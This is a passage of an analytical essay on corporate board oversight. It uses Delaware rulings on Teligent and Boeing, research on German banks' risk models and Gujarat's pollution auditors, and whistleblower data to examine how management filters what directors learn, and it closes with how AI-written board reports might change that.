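The emails gave him unusually direct evidence of how information was left out of the board's papers. In September 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Teligent's main laboratory and cited five problems. Before the board met less than a week later, the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, emailed the chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, that the slides should probably include something about the inspection. Richardson agreed that they needed to tell the board, but not on a slide, because "formal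 slides tend to indicate we know exactly where we are going". Neither the slides nor the minutes mention the inspection.

The board's first recorded discussion of the FDA's concerns came more than a year later, after another inspection. Grenfell-Gardner told directors he did not expect the inspection to affect future drug approvals. The audit committee's minutes for 30 meetings between 2017 and 2021 contain no reference to FDA rules. In 2019, before a further inspection, Grenfell-Gardner wanted to close off part of one facility, and the facility's manager wrote to him, "We don't have enough lipstick for that pig." The FDA sent the company a formal warning letter that November, and Teligent filed for bankruptcy in October 2021.

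McCormick let the claims against the directors and two officers go ahead but dismissed those against the chief financial officer. She wrote that the result "should be no surprise" given the plaintiff's advantages. These are still allegations. An ordinary shareholder with only the 2016 slides and minutes would have seen no mention of an inspection, and would not have known that two executives had discussed whether to mention one.

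### The 2021 Boeing ruling

Boeing's lawyers argued that its board had overseen the 737 MAX before the crashes. They cited the audit committee's work on risk, directors' visits to the factories, and the board's attention to the FAA's certification of the plane. Vice Chancellor Zurn found that the shareholders had plausibly alleged otherwise. They alleged that the board tracked certification to see when deliveries and revenue would start. The executives in charge of engineering and of safety for commercial airplanes first presented to the board in April 2019, after both crashes.

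The court compared the allegations against Boeing's directors with those in *Marchand* almost point by point and found them "remarkably similar". Management decided when to mention safety to the directors and what to tell them. The information was "one-sided at best and false at worst", and the directors accepted it without asking for more.

The shareholders also won on their claim that the directors ignored warnings. Directors normally need an internal system to learn about wrongdoing, but they could learn of the Lion Air crash without one. After the crash, they accepted the chief executive's denial of the press reports about MCAS and put off an investigation. Zurn viewed this as worse than a failed attempt to address a red flag.

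Her evidence that directors knew they were falling short came partly from their own words. She relied on the email in which Arthur Collins recalled how Medtronic's board put product safety first. David Calhoun, who had also served on Medtronic's board, later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the fleet. The shareholders said this was false. Both men clearly knew by then what good oversight looked like, but it is less clear that an email written after the second crash shows what the other directors understood before the first. Collins might also reasonably feel that the court used his candour against the board.

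Zurn dismissed the claim that the directors had wrongly let Dennis Muilenburg leave with stock awards worth about $38.6 million, because they could have had a legitimate reason to want him to leave quietly. The rest of the case against them survived, and the two sides settled in November 2021. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million.

Boeing also agreed that its board would have a committee on aerospace safety and at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. An internal safety organisation would report to the committee and to the chief engineer, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board. Boeing had already created the committee and the safety organisation in 2019 in response to the crashes, so the settlement partly secured existing changes.

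### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with faulty rivets. To replace them, workers at Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts that held the plug in place. Nobody put the bolts back, recorded removing them or inspected the finished job.

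Shareholders sued again. They could hardly say this time that the board had no system, so they argued that it had ignored warnings.

| | 737 MAX crashes (2021 ruling) | Door plug (2026 ruling) |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee on airplane safety | None before the crashes | At least 23 meetings from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Safety at full board meetings | Not a regular topic | Discussed at every meeting |
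| Reports on safety | Occasional, when management chose | Regular, from management |
| Employees' safety complaints | No route to the board | Regular updates on the complaints programme |
| First board-level meeting after the accident | An optional call 25 days after the Lion Air crash | The safety committee met within a day |
| Main claim against directors | Survived, then settled | Dismissed |

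Management wrote the papers in both periods. What had changed was that the directors now required them.

The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with extracts from three years of these papers and presented nearly every update as a red flag. Zurn found that none of the warnings qualified. A red flag must be a warning so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must concern a breach of the law or some other coming disaster rather than an ordinary business risk, and it must be closely connected to the harm that followed.

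| What management reported | Part in the accident | Why it did not count |
|---|---|---|
| New and inexperienced workers | Nobody on the job had experience of opening door plugs | Business risk |
| Defects in suppliers' parts | The rivets were faulty | Business risk |
| Repairs and work done out of sequence | Workers opened the plug to replace the rivets | Business risk |
| Formal FAA notices, with no subject given | Nobody recorded the removal of the bolts | No sign that directors knew the notices were about removal records |
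| Workers wrongly certifying steps as complete | Unclear from the ruling | Management was working on it |
| Debris in planes, poor control of tools and parts, pressure on employees who certify planes for the FAA | None alleged | No link to the accident |

The warnings in the first three rows described the conditions behind the accident fairly well. They failed because a company may lawfully hire inexperienced people and repair defective parts, and courts give directors wide freedom to decide how much of that risk to take. Business risk is hard to separate from legal risk in an aircraft factory, where a new mechanic who forgets to record removing a part has also broken an FAA rule. After the accident, the FAA identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance at Boeing and Spirit.

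The shareholders also argued that the board had set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. They relied on a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly consciously chosen to break mine-safety laws. Zurn found nothing similar at Boeing. In a December 2022 presentation, Boeing's managers had identified staffing, quality and supplies as risks to the schedule and moved the target of 38 planes a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023.

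### What the reports told Boeing's directors

When workers finish a manufacturing step, they "stamp" it to certify that they followed the rules. The board's safety committee had known since early 2022 that some stamps were wrong. That year management told the audit committee that it had studied the causes, introduced new mandatory training and simplified the work instructions. In 2023 management reported more training and communication, but also that the rate of violations had stayed steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet shown "meaningful improvement".

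Zurn read this as an account of a continuing risk that management was dealing with step by step. In her view the reports gave the directors no cause to act, so she did not need to ask whether they had. A sceptical director reading the same page might have found each plan somewhat reassuring when it was new but, after two years with no change in the figures, taken the plans as evidence that management did not know how to fix the problem.

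Directors learned less from the FAA notices. The audit committee's annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the agency had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders argued that some of these concerned Boeing's rules for recording the removal of parts, which was one of the things that went wrong with the door plug. But they had worked this out from a later plea agreement between Boeing and prosecutors, and could not show that anyone had told the directors, so the notices were not a red flag about removals.

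This is sound as law, because a director cannot consciously ignore something she doesn't know. But the ruling creates an awkward incentive, because the missing detail helped the directors' defence. Grossman's customers would have assumed the worst about a notice with no subject, or at least asked what it was about.

### A duty to have reports, not accurate ones

A board can therefore meet its duty even if the reports it receives are incomplete or slanted. A court considers whether the directors tried to have a reporting system and how they responded to the red flags it revealed. The court considers whether the reports were accurate only if the directors had reason to know that they weren't.

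A one-sided report from management can hurt or protect directors, depending on whether the board has set up a way to oversee the risk. At Blue Bell, and at Boeing before the crashes, such reports counted against the directors because they had never required anything better. Once a board has a committee and a schedule for reviewing the risk, a one-sided report tends to protect the directors, because it is the reason they did not know about the problem.

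Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. It also covers the company's records, reports from employees and board committees, and the advice of outside experts, if the experts were chosen with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence. A director who approves a factory because the chief engineer told her it was safe does not have to pay damages if he was wrong, or if he was lying and she had no reason to suspect it. The section was written with human authors in mind, so it is uncertain how it applies to AI-written reports.

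The protection weakens once a director has reason to doubt management's account. Boeing's directors had newspaper reports that contradicted Muilenburg, and Zurn held their passive acceptance of his account against them. Wells Fargo's directors had also stopped trusting Carrie Tolstedt's presentations well before they learned how many employees the bank had dismissed. In 2017 a federal judge in California, applying Delaware law, let a derivative suit against them go ahead, and insurers later paid $240 million to settle it. The shareholders could point to warnings from outside management, including press coverage and lawsuits. Independent channels can therefore inform directors and also make them legally answerable, since it is hard to claim good-faith reliance on management's account after reading another that contradicts it.

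Other laws cover some of what the Caremark duty does not. In December 2024 a federal court in Virginia allowed claims that Boeing had misled investors about its oversight of safety. Zurn did not think this helped the shareholders in her case, because misleading investors about oversight is a different wrong from failing to oversee. Boeing's directors may therefore be held responsible for what the company told the market about safety, though not for the quality of what management told them.

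### Paperwork and candour

Suppose a company lawyer has read both Boeing rulings and is editing a safety paper for the board. The draft reads, "The FAA has opened a formal case because mechanics are removing parts without recording it." The lawyer changes this to "We received several formal notices from the FAA this year, and mitigation plans are in place." The new sentence is true, but it leaves the directors less well informed and makes them harder to sue.

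Critics of the duty worry that a board can convince a judge it takes safety seriously by adding committees, meetings and dashboards, even if its directors learn little from them. If the extra pages are vague, or if directors have about a minute for each, they may know little more than before. Boeing's reforms had some effect. The safety committee met within a day of the door plug failure, and some of its members inspected the factory two weeks later. But the reforms had not stopped a plane from leaving that factory without four bolts.

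The opposite worry is that harsher liability would make the reports worse. Zurn warned that the shareholders' theory would turn the volume and depth of Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The stamping reports support her warning. In them, someone at Boeing told the directors in writing that two years of effort had achieved nothing measurable. Tolstedt told Wells Fargo's board less. If that sentence about Boeing's efforts had been enough to let the lawsuit proceed, the next year's author would have been under pressure to leave it out.

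Harsher liability might also drive good directors away from what is a part-time job. Boeing put the cost of the MAX crisis at $20 billion by 2020, before litigation, which would be about $1.7 billion for each of twelve directors. Allen gave a related reason for leniency, which was that directors who might have to pay for honest mistakes would steer companies away from worthwhile risks. In practice insurers have usually paid, as they did at Boeing and Wells Fargo, so the case for leniency is weaker than the $1.7 billion figure makes it look. But insurance has limits, and a company cannot reimburse a director who a court has found acted in bad faith.

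The case against harsher liability is strong when shareholders treat every page of a board pack as a red flag, but much weaker for the FAA notices. Directors who learn that a regulator has taken formal action against the company could find out why by asking one question. Requiring them to ask it would not punish anyone for candour, because a candid report would already contain the answer.

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (2023) that the law should give directors stronger duties to acquire information, including about how well the company's compliance programme works and about serious misconduct it has detected. Breaking the law can be profitable for a company and its managers, she reasons, so directors may be more comfortable not knowing about it. Directors who have the information can't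 plead ignorance and must either act or face the consequences.

Such a duty would have required the board to obtain information about the subject of the FAA notices. Directors would remain free to decide how to respond, so judges need not second-guess production schedules. The weakness is that management would still supply most of the information. Requiring a board to obtain the number of wrong stamps does not ensure that anyone counts them properly, and companies could reduce the required topics to more headings in the board pack. The duty would probably work best if some of the information had to come directly from compliance staff or internal auditors.

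### What shareholders can see

Shareholders need specific facts before they can question witnesses, so their case depends largely on which company records they can get first. Section 220 of the *General Corporation Law* lets them inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. In the first Boeing case, they received more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. These included directors' emails, and Zurn treated one from Collins as direct evidence of what the directors knew. Because the shareholders had received so much material, she also thought it reasonable to infer that anything helpful to the directors but missing from the records did not exist.

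Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025, a month after the door plug lawsuit reached the Court of Chancery. A shareholder can now normally inspect only a defined set of formal records, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials that directors received in connection with actions they took, recent annual financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The set does not include emails. A court can order a company to produce other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. If a company has kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

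Companies had complained that inspection requests were turning into expensive litigation before any lawsuit was filed, and the 630,000 pages give that complaint some support. Under the new limits, a shareholder can still show that a board had no system, because minutes that never mention food safety are good evidence that nobody discussed it. But it will be much harder to show that directors received a warning by email and ignored it, or that executives kept a fact off the slides. A shareholder would not normally be able to obtain Grenfell-Gardner's exchange with Richardson, for example.

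At the stage when most oversight claims are decided, the judge will increasingly read the board pack and the minutes, which management largely prepared. If a board paper omitted the subject of an FAA notice, the judge, like the directors, will not learn it from that paper.

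## Which checks catch what management leaves out?

When a board paper leaves out the subject of an FAA notice, a director can ask to see the notice, visit the factory or talk to a mechanic. Such checks are hard to evaluate because a researcher has to find out what management left out. Two studies did this, one by comparing the share of borrowers that German banks expected to default with the share that actually did, and the other by sending engineers to re-test the smoke and wastewater of Indian factories soon after the official auditors had visited.

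### German banks that rated their own loans

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers fail to repay. In 2007 Germany adopted international rules called Basel II, which let banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. A bank estimated each corporate borrower's probability of default within a year, and the lower the estimate, the less capital it needed. Supervisors had to approve every model first, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

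Only 45 of Germany's largest banks used their own models to determine how much capital they needed. Supervisors approved these models in stages, so for several years a bank could have some loans for which its estimates determined its capital requirement and others for which it reported estimates that had no effect on capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared the two groups in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), using the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012.

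| | Estimates affected capital | Estimates had no effect on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate (smaller sample) | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks slightly overestimated defaults when nothing depended on the estimates, but underestimated them in every year of the study when a higher estimate would have cost them money. The underestimate was largest in 2008, when they predicted that 1.5 per cent of these borrowers would default and 3.1 per cent did. The same banks' estimates for their other loans did not show this bias, even though those loans went through the same financial crisis.

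The two groups contained different borrowers, which might have explained the result. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks at once, where one bank's estimate affected its capital and the other's did not. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default in the next year. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

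Under the Basel formula, lowering an already low estimate of defaults saved a bank more capital than lowering a high one by the same amount, and the bias was worst among the low estimates. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted a default rate of 0.06 per cent, and the actual rate was 0.53 per cent, almost nine times as high. Honest errors would produce some of this gap, because many of the lowest estimates will be low by mistake. But honest errors should also make the highest estimates too high on average, and those were too low as well.

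Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower default estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same company. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the banks' required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

It is less clear whether anyone at the banks knew. They charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests that their loan officers judged the risk more accurately than the models estimated it. (Behn and colleagues had to infer interest rates from companies' accounts, and could do so for only about 12,000 loan records.) But there is also a fairly innocent explanation. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model happens to underestimate the company's risk may offer the best terms and win the business.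 That bank would then accumulate borrowers whose risk its model underestimates.

The timing of the loans is consistent with either explanation. Estimates for existing loans did not fall when the loans came under the new rules. The excess optimism was concentrated in loans that the banks made after the reform, where it was about one percentage point greater by 2010 than in loans from the year before. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, though they think the most natural reading is that the banks used their discretion to reduce their requirements. They cite three other papers that confirm their findings in different settings. Whatever the banks intended, they had less capital to absorb losses than the regulator thought.

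Giving the banks more freedom to correct their models would probably not have helped. Some of them estimated both the likelihood of default and how much the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. The loans they assessed this way had lower capital requirements and higher losses.

### Auditors whom the factory pays

A board or regulator that doubts a firm's self-reported figures can have an outsider check them. The Indian state of Gujarat has required such checks since 1996, when its High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit of their air and water emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

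Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year randomised trial. It covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

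- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-tested a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within about two weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

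Late in the second year, the researchers also re-tested a sample of factories under the old system. Those factories' auditors had no warning that this could happen. The re-tests gave an independent measure of pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-tests | 56% | 62% |
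| False compliance (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The remaining false reports were in the water readings, where auditors still overstated compliance by about 11 percentage points.

Under the old system, auditors had been careful to misreport readings as only just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19 per cent of the re-tests fell in that range, and 59 per cent of them were over the limit. A reading slightly below the limit clears the factory without attracting the attention that a very clean one might.

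Some of the gap could have arisen even if the auditors were honest, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters for the day, whereas the engineers arrived unannounced. But cleaning up for a visit would not explain why the readings fell so consistently just under the limit, or why audits cost less than the laboratory work.

Several auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the central pool paid it than when the factory did. The firms were much more accurate when their income didn't depend on the factory, so the regulator did not need to find more honest auditors.

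The effect on pollution is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated effect also depends partly on extremely high readings at a few factories under the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

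Not many more factories came within the limit either. The worst polluters cleaned up somewhat and the rest barely changed. Better information changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on it. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with below 10 per cent for readings less than 50 per cent over the limit.

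### What the trial cannot separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool, the re-tests and the accuracy bonus together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no re-tests can keep the money and go on inventing readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when results are occasionally re-tested. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees still can't afford to take the samples.

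Weaker evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped, provided that nothing else changed when it began. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the reformed group at that point, while it stayed flat in the other group. A company that copies only one element of the reform, such as rotating its auditors more often, can't cite the trial as evidence that the change will work.

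In each year of the trial, roughly three in ten factories filed no audit, and the reform did little to change that. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the re-tests might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300.

The researchers argue more broadly that nearly all auditors have the same conflict of interest. In every market they knew of, the party being audited hired the auditor directly. The energy trader Enron, for instance, paid the accounting firm that approved its accounts. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under a new oversight body. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets,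 also wanted companies to be required to change auditors regularly, but the act did not include this requirement.

Gujarat's solution would not transfer easily to company accounts. An engineer can measure the smoke from an unfamiliar boiler on her first day, but a financial auditor may need a year or more to understand a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors. Re-testing is also harder because two honest accountants can disagree about what a half-built factory is worth, while two engineers who sample the same wastewater ten days apart should get similar readings.

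Boards could still use parts of the design. An audit committee could choose a random tenth of the company's safety tests and pay a different laboratory to repeat them. The committee would have to choose the tests itself, because a manager who picked them could leave out tests from a bad factory.

### Who exposes fraud

Managers who commit fraud try to hide it from auditors as well as the board, and other people often discover it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) collected the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who revealed each one. In this early version of the paper, later revised, employees accounted for 19 per cent of the cases, industry regulators for 16, the media and auditors for 14 each, and the SEC for 6. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35 per cent of the cases before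 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

The published version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), attributes the pattern partly to access to information and partly to what people stand to gain. An employee may see false invoices that an investor never will, but she also has more to lose. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the paper's conclusion that employees generally "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exceptions are employees who can bring a qui tam suit under American law. If a company has cheated the government, an employee with evidence can sue and keep part of the money recovered.

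A study of this kind can include only frauds that became public. Suppose companies start 300 frauds. Auditors stop 60 before anyone outside hears about them, 100 become public and 140 never do. If auditors reveal 14 of the public cases and employees reveal 19, employees look more useful, even though auditors caught 74 frauds in all, nearly four times as many as employees. The study could also understate how useful employees are, if they knew about many of the 140 hidden frauds but were afraid to report them.

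The shares therefore can't show which watchdog is best or how much fraud there is, but they do show that a board or regulator relying only on auditors would have missed most of the frauds that became public, or heard about them later. The two measurement studies avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone suspecting fraud. Loans default whether or not anyone is suspicious, and the engineers in Gujarat tested factories without waiting for a complaint.

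### What a busy hotline means

Most employees who notice something wrong don't go to a newspaper or a court, and many companies have a hotline they can use instead. A board may see the number of calls once a quarter, but a high number could mean either that the company has more problems or that its employees report more of them. A company with 10 problems whose employees report six will have twice as many reports as a company with 30 problems whose employees report three.

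Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines to over half of the 500 largest American companies, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Stubben and Welch counted a hotline as more active if employees made more reports and gave more detail, and if management followed up more often.

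Companies with more active hotlines faced fewer significant lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* reports that they also received fewer and smaller government fines. Companies with weak governance, weak internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings tended to use their hotlines less. In a summary of the research, Stubben and Welch (2018) conclude that more reports are a sign that management is trying to get ahead of problems, not necessarily that the company has more of them.

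The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. A well-run company might have both a trusted hotline and few lawsuits even if the hotline didn't prevent any. NAVEX also has an interest in the result, though that doesn't make it wrong. A trial that randomly chose which companies promoted their hotlines would give stronger evidence.

An executive can also misuse the finding. Carrie Tolstedt used much the same explanation to present Wells Fargo's 700 whistleblower complaints as reassuring, but she later presented a fall in hotline complaints as good news too.

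Comparing companies reveals little about a trend inside one of them. If reports about sales rise much faster than reports about everything else, a general increase in willingness to speak up is a poor explanation, because it should raise the other categories too. Directors would learn more from the subjects of the reports, the share that investigators confirmed and what later happened to the employees who made them. They could also ask management in advance what number of reports would worry it.

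### Comparing the independent channels

Each independent channel bypasses a different part of management's editing.

| Channel | What it bypasses | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspection | The firm's chance to prepare | The inspector measures the wrong thing |
| Resident examiners, who work at the firm full time | Briefings and scheduled visits | They come to trust the managers they see every day |
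| Direct access to raw data | Selection, aggregation and framing | Nobody analyses the data, or staff falsify the entries |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | The managers whose controls it tests | Auditors depend on the firm for their careers and share its assumptions |
| Employee meetings without executives | The chain of command | People are afraid to talk, or the ones who know aren't in the room |
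| Rewards for whistleblowers | All of management | Help arrives late and only from people who recognise wrongdoing |

The best evidence is for unannounced inspection, which is how the re-tests in Gujarat worked. But the engineers there knew which pollutants to measure and what the limits were. Surprise visits catch departures from a standard and are little help when the standard is wrong. An unannounced inspector at Boeing's factory in 2017 could have found a missing bolt, but would have missed the main danger in MCAS, its reliance on a single sensor, because that was part of the design.

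Resident examiners have longer to learn which questions to ask, and they can follow up the same afternoon. None of these studies measures how much resident examiners find. They also risk coming to see the firm as its managers do. The OCC's examiners accepted Tolstedt's explanation of the complaints partly because of the bank's reputation. Moving examiners to a different firm every few years would limit this risk, but each newcomer would have to learn the business from scratch, and managers would be the easiest people to learn it from.

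Someone looking for something specific can learn a great deal from raw data. Every loan that Behn and colleagues used was already in the central bank's records. The supervisors had hundreds of models to check and examined each one separately, with too few defaults per model to show a clear pattern. The researchers pooled all the loans and compared predictions with outcomes. Supervisors did lack data on interest rates, which would have suggested where to look. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models with more than 200 on-site examinations. Later rules, known as Basel III, also limit how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement, so less now depends on the models' estimates.

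A board can make the same comparison with very little data. It can keep every forecast management gives it, such as the cost of a project or the date of a repair, and have an assistant list the outcomes alongside a year later. A division whose forecasts always err in its favor probably needs closer checking, although bad luck can look similar over a few forecasts.

Internal auditors already know the firm and can usually open any file. At Wells Fargo they could also report directly to the board, but this was not enough, because they found the dismissals reassuring. Evidence from pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests asking who sets internal auditors' pay, who chooses what they test and whether anyone repeats a sample of their work. Applying that evidence to salaried employees is an extrapolation, so it should be tested separately.

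A meeting with employees is more likely to reveal a problem when more of the workforce knows about it. Suppose a director meets 20 randomly chosen employees without their managers. If 30 per cent of the workforce knows about a problem, at least one of the 20 almost certainly does. If only 2 per cent know, the chance is about one in three (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), and that person still has to be willing to mention it. Such meetings would have suited Wells Fargo, where pressure to sell affected thousands of branch staff. At Boeing, mainly specialists knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, so a director would have had to ask to meet the engineers and test pilots who worked on flight controls.

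Selecting staff at random for meetings also stops a manager from choosing only loyal people, but it doesn't remove the fear of retaliation. Meeting many people individually may help, since a manager then can't easily tell who raised a problem.

Rewards can overcome an employee's fear better than any other channel, because they compensate her for the risk of losing her career. In the 2007 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues found that money influenced the detection of fraud against the government without producing more frivolous suits. They suggested extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. Congress created a reward programme for violations of securities law in 2010.

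However, rewards don't uncover mistakes that employees don't know they have made. Michael Teal, the engineer who approved the MCAS redesign, didn't know that it relied on one sensor, so he had nothing to report. A reward that grows with the money recovered may also tempt an employee to wait until the damage is larger. And because the government pays the reward, the board may be among the last to hear about the problem.

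### Will managers become less candid?

Executives often dislike these channels, sometimes for legitimate reasons. A chief executive who knows that directors are questioning his staff may stop thinking aloud in front of the directors, which is the danger the friendly-board model describes. Employees may also write fewer frank internal documents. At Wells Fargo, Claudia Russ Anderson preferred to describe sales practices orally because regulators could read the slides.

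None of the four studies measures how much less managers disclose when overseers bypass them, so the size of this loss is unknown. It is probably smallest where oversight is most needed. Wells Fargo's directors already distrusted Tolstedt, so they would have lost little candour from her by going straight to the bank's investigators. A board could lose more by bypassing a chief executive who is open and competent.

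A check can be designed to signal less distrust. In Gujarat, every auditor in the reformed system faced the same one-in-five chance of a re-test, so being re-tested did not imply suspicion. Similarly, a board that visits factories chosen at random signals less distrust than one that visits a factory after a rumour. The board can also get counts of things like failed tests or dismissals from independent sources and still ask executives how to respond. Managers could see the findings and add comments before the meeting, as long as they can't change the findings.

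How an overseer uses a figure also affects how accurately it is reported. The German banks gave fairly accurate estimates when nothing depended on them and biased ones when their capital requirements did. An overseer that attaches a penalty to every figure therefore gives people a reason to distort all of them. But the factories in Gujarat cleaned up mainly where they faced serious penalties, so an overseer that never acts on what it learns will change little. A board might keep reports of near-accidents out of the bonus scheme, so that people go on filing them, and pay an outside laboratory to repeat the product tests that do affect bonuses.

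## What changes when AI systems write the reports?

An AI system can now do most of the work of turning the technician's log at the heater company into the page the director read. It can combine the factories' results, draft the board paper, soften the wording and write the summary at the front. The director can also paste the paper into a chatbot and read its summary instead. Both summaries are AI-written reports, meaning that an AI system selected or drafted their content, whether or not a person reviewed it.

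### How far the practice has spread

In a survey of 104 directors of American public companies, 82 per cent had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66 per cent in September 2025. Roughly 30 per cent had used it to summarise board papers or meeting materials, according to Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*. Diligent, which sells software to boards, helped run the survey. Another vendor's survey, OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), puts directors' use at 92 per cent.

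Company secretaries see much less of this. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), written with the Society for Corporate Governance, surveyed mostly secretaries and in-house lawyers. At public companies, 71 per cent were unsure whether directors had used AI for meetings, and 47 per cent said the company did not expressly support it. Both findings can be right, because many directors use their own accounts. In *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (2026), Lang, Lien and Timmermans found that about three in four respondents had at least tried AI in board work. Most users relied on public tools such as ChatGPT, and only 18 per cent had an enterprise plan. The respondents were keener on AI than most directors, so Lang and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound.

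There is less evidence about who drafts the board papers. Some comments in Deloitte's survey suggest that staff preparing board materials accounted for part of the reported AI use. In Norway, about a third of those who used AI had it help with agendas, and nearly as many had it draft minutes. In Delaware, a judge may later read a board's minutes as evidence of what it discussed. Few companies seem to have rules for checking AI output. Only 8 per cent of the public companies in Deloitte's survey expected anyone to review the output or check it against its sources when directors used AI.

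Regulators have started using AI too. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff a language model called Elsa, which the agency said could summarise reports of side effects and help identify sites to inspect.

### The five filters again

AI could weaken selection, because it can read everything. Suppose the heater company receives 40,000 customer messages a year and its risk staff read only those that mention an injury. An AI system reads them all. Forty messages describe overheating, and the system flags 36 of them, but it also wrongly flags about 800 others, or 2 per cent of the rest. Fewer than one in twenty flagged messages describes overheating, so somebody still has to decide which ones to pass on. But the company now has 36 cases to sort by factory, when before it might have had two or three.

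Selection by AI can also be harder to notice. An analyst who leaves a complaint out of a paper has read the complaint and may remember it later, but if an AI system leaves it out, perhaps nobody at head office ever reads it.

Directors could gain the most by seeing the data behind aggregated figures. A director who can query the test data could ask for the failure rate at each factory and see that one factory had 29 of the 48 failures. She would not see the 12 others that the supervisor labelled "test errors" unless the system could also open the technician's log, where they still appear as failures. *AI in the Boardroom*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, suggests that AI tools could "rebalance the information dynamic between boards and management". That seems right if the board decides which data the tool can open, but if management decides, directors can query only the data that management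 has selected.

Reporting thresholds exist mostly because people have limited time to read, so AI should let companies lower them. A recent British case that did not involve AI shows the limits of this. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* summarises an inquiry into the murders of babies at an English hospital. The inquiry found that staff had under-graded deaths and not recorded some sudden deteriorations, and that the board lacked the information it needed. It calls for hospital boards to be monitoring every child and baby death by 31 March 2027. Software could apply the same grading rules to every death, but it could not grade a deterioration that nobody had recorded.

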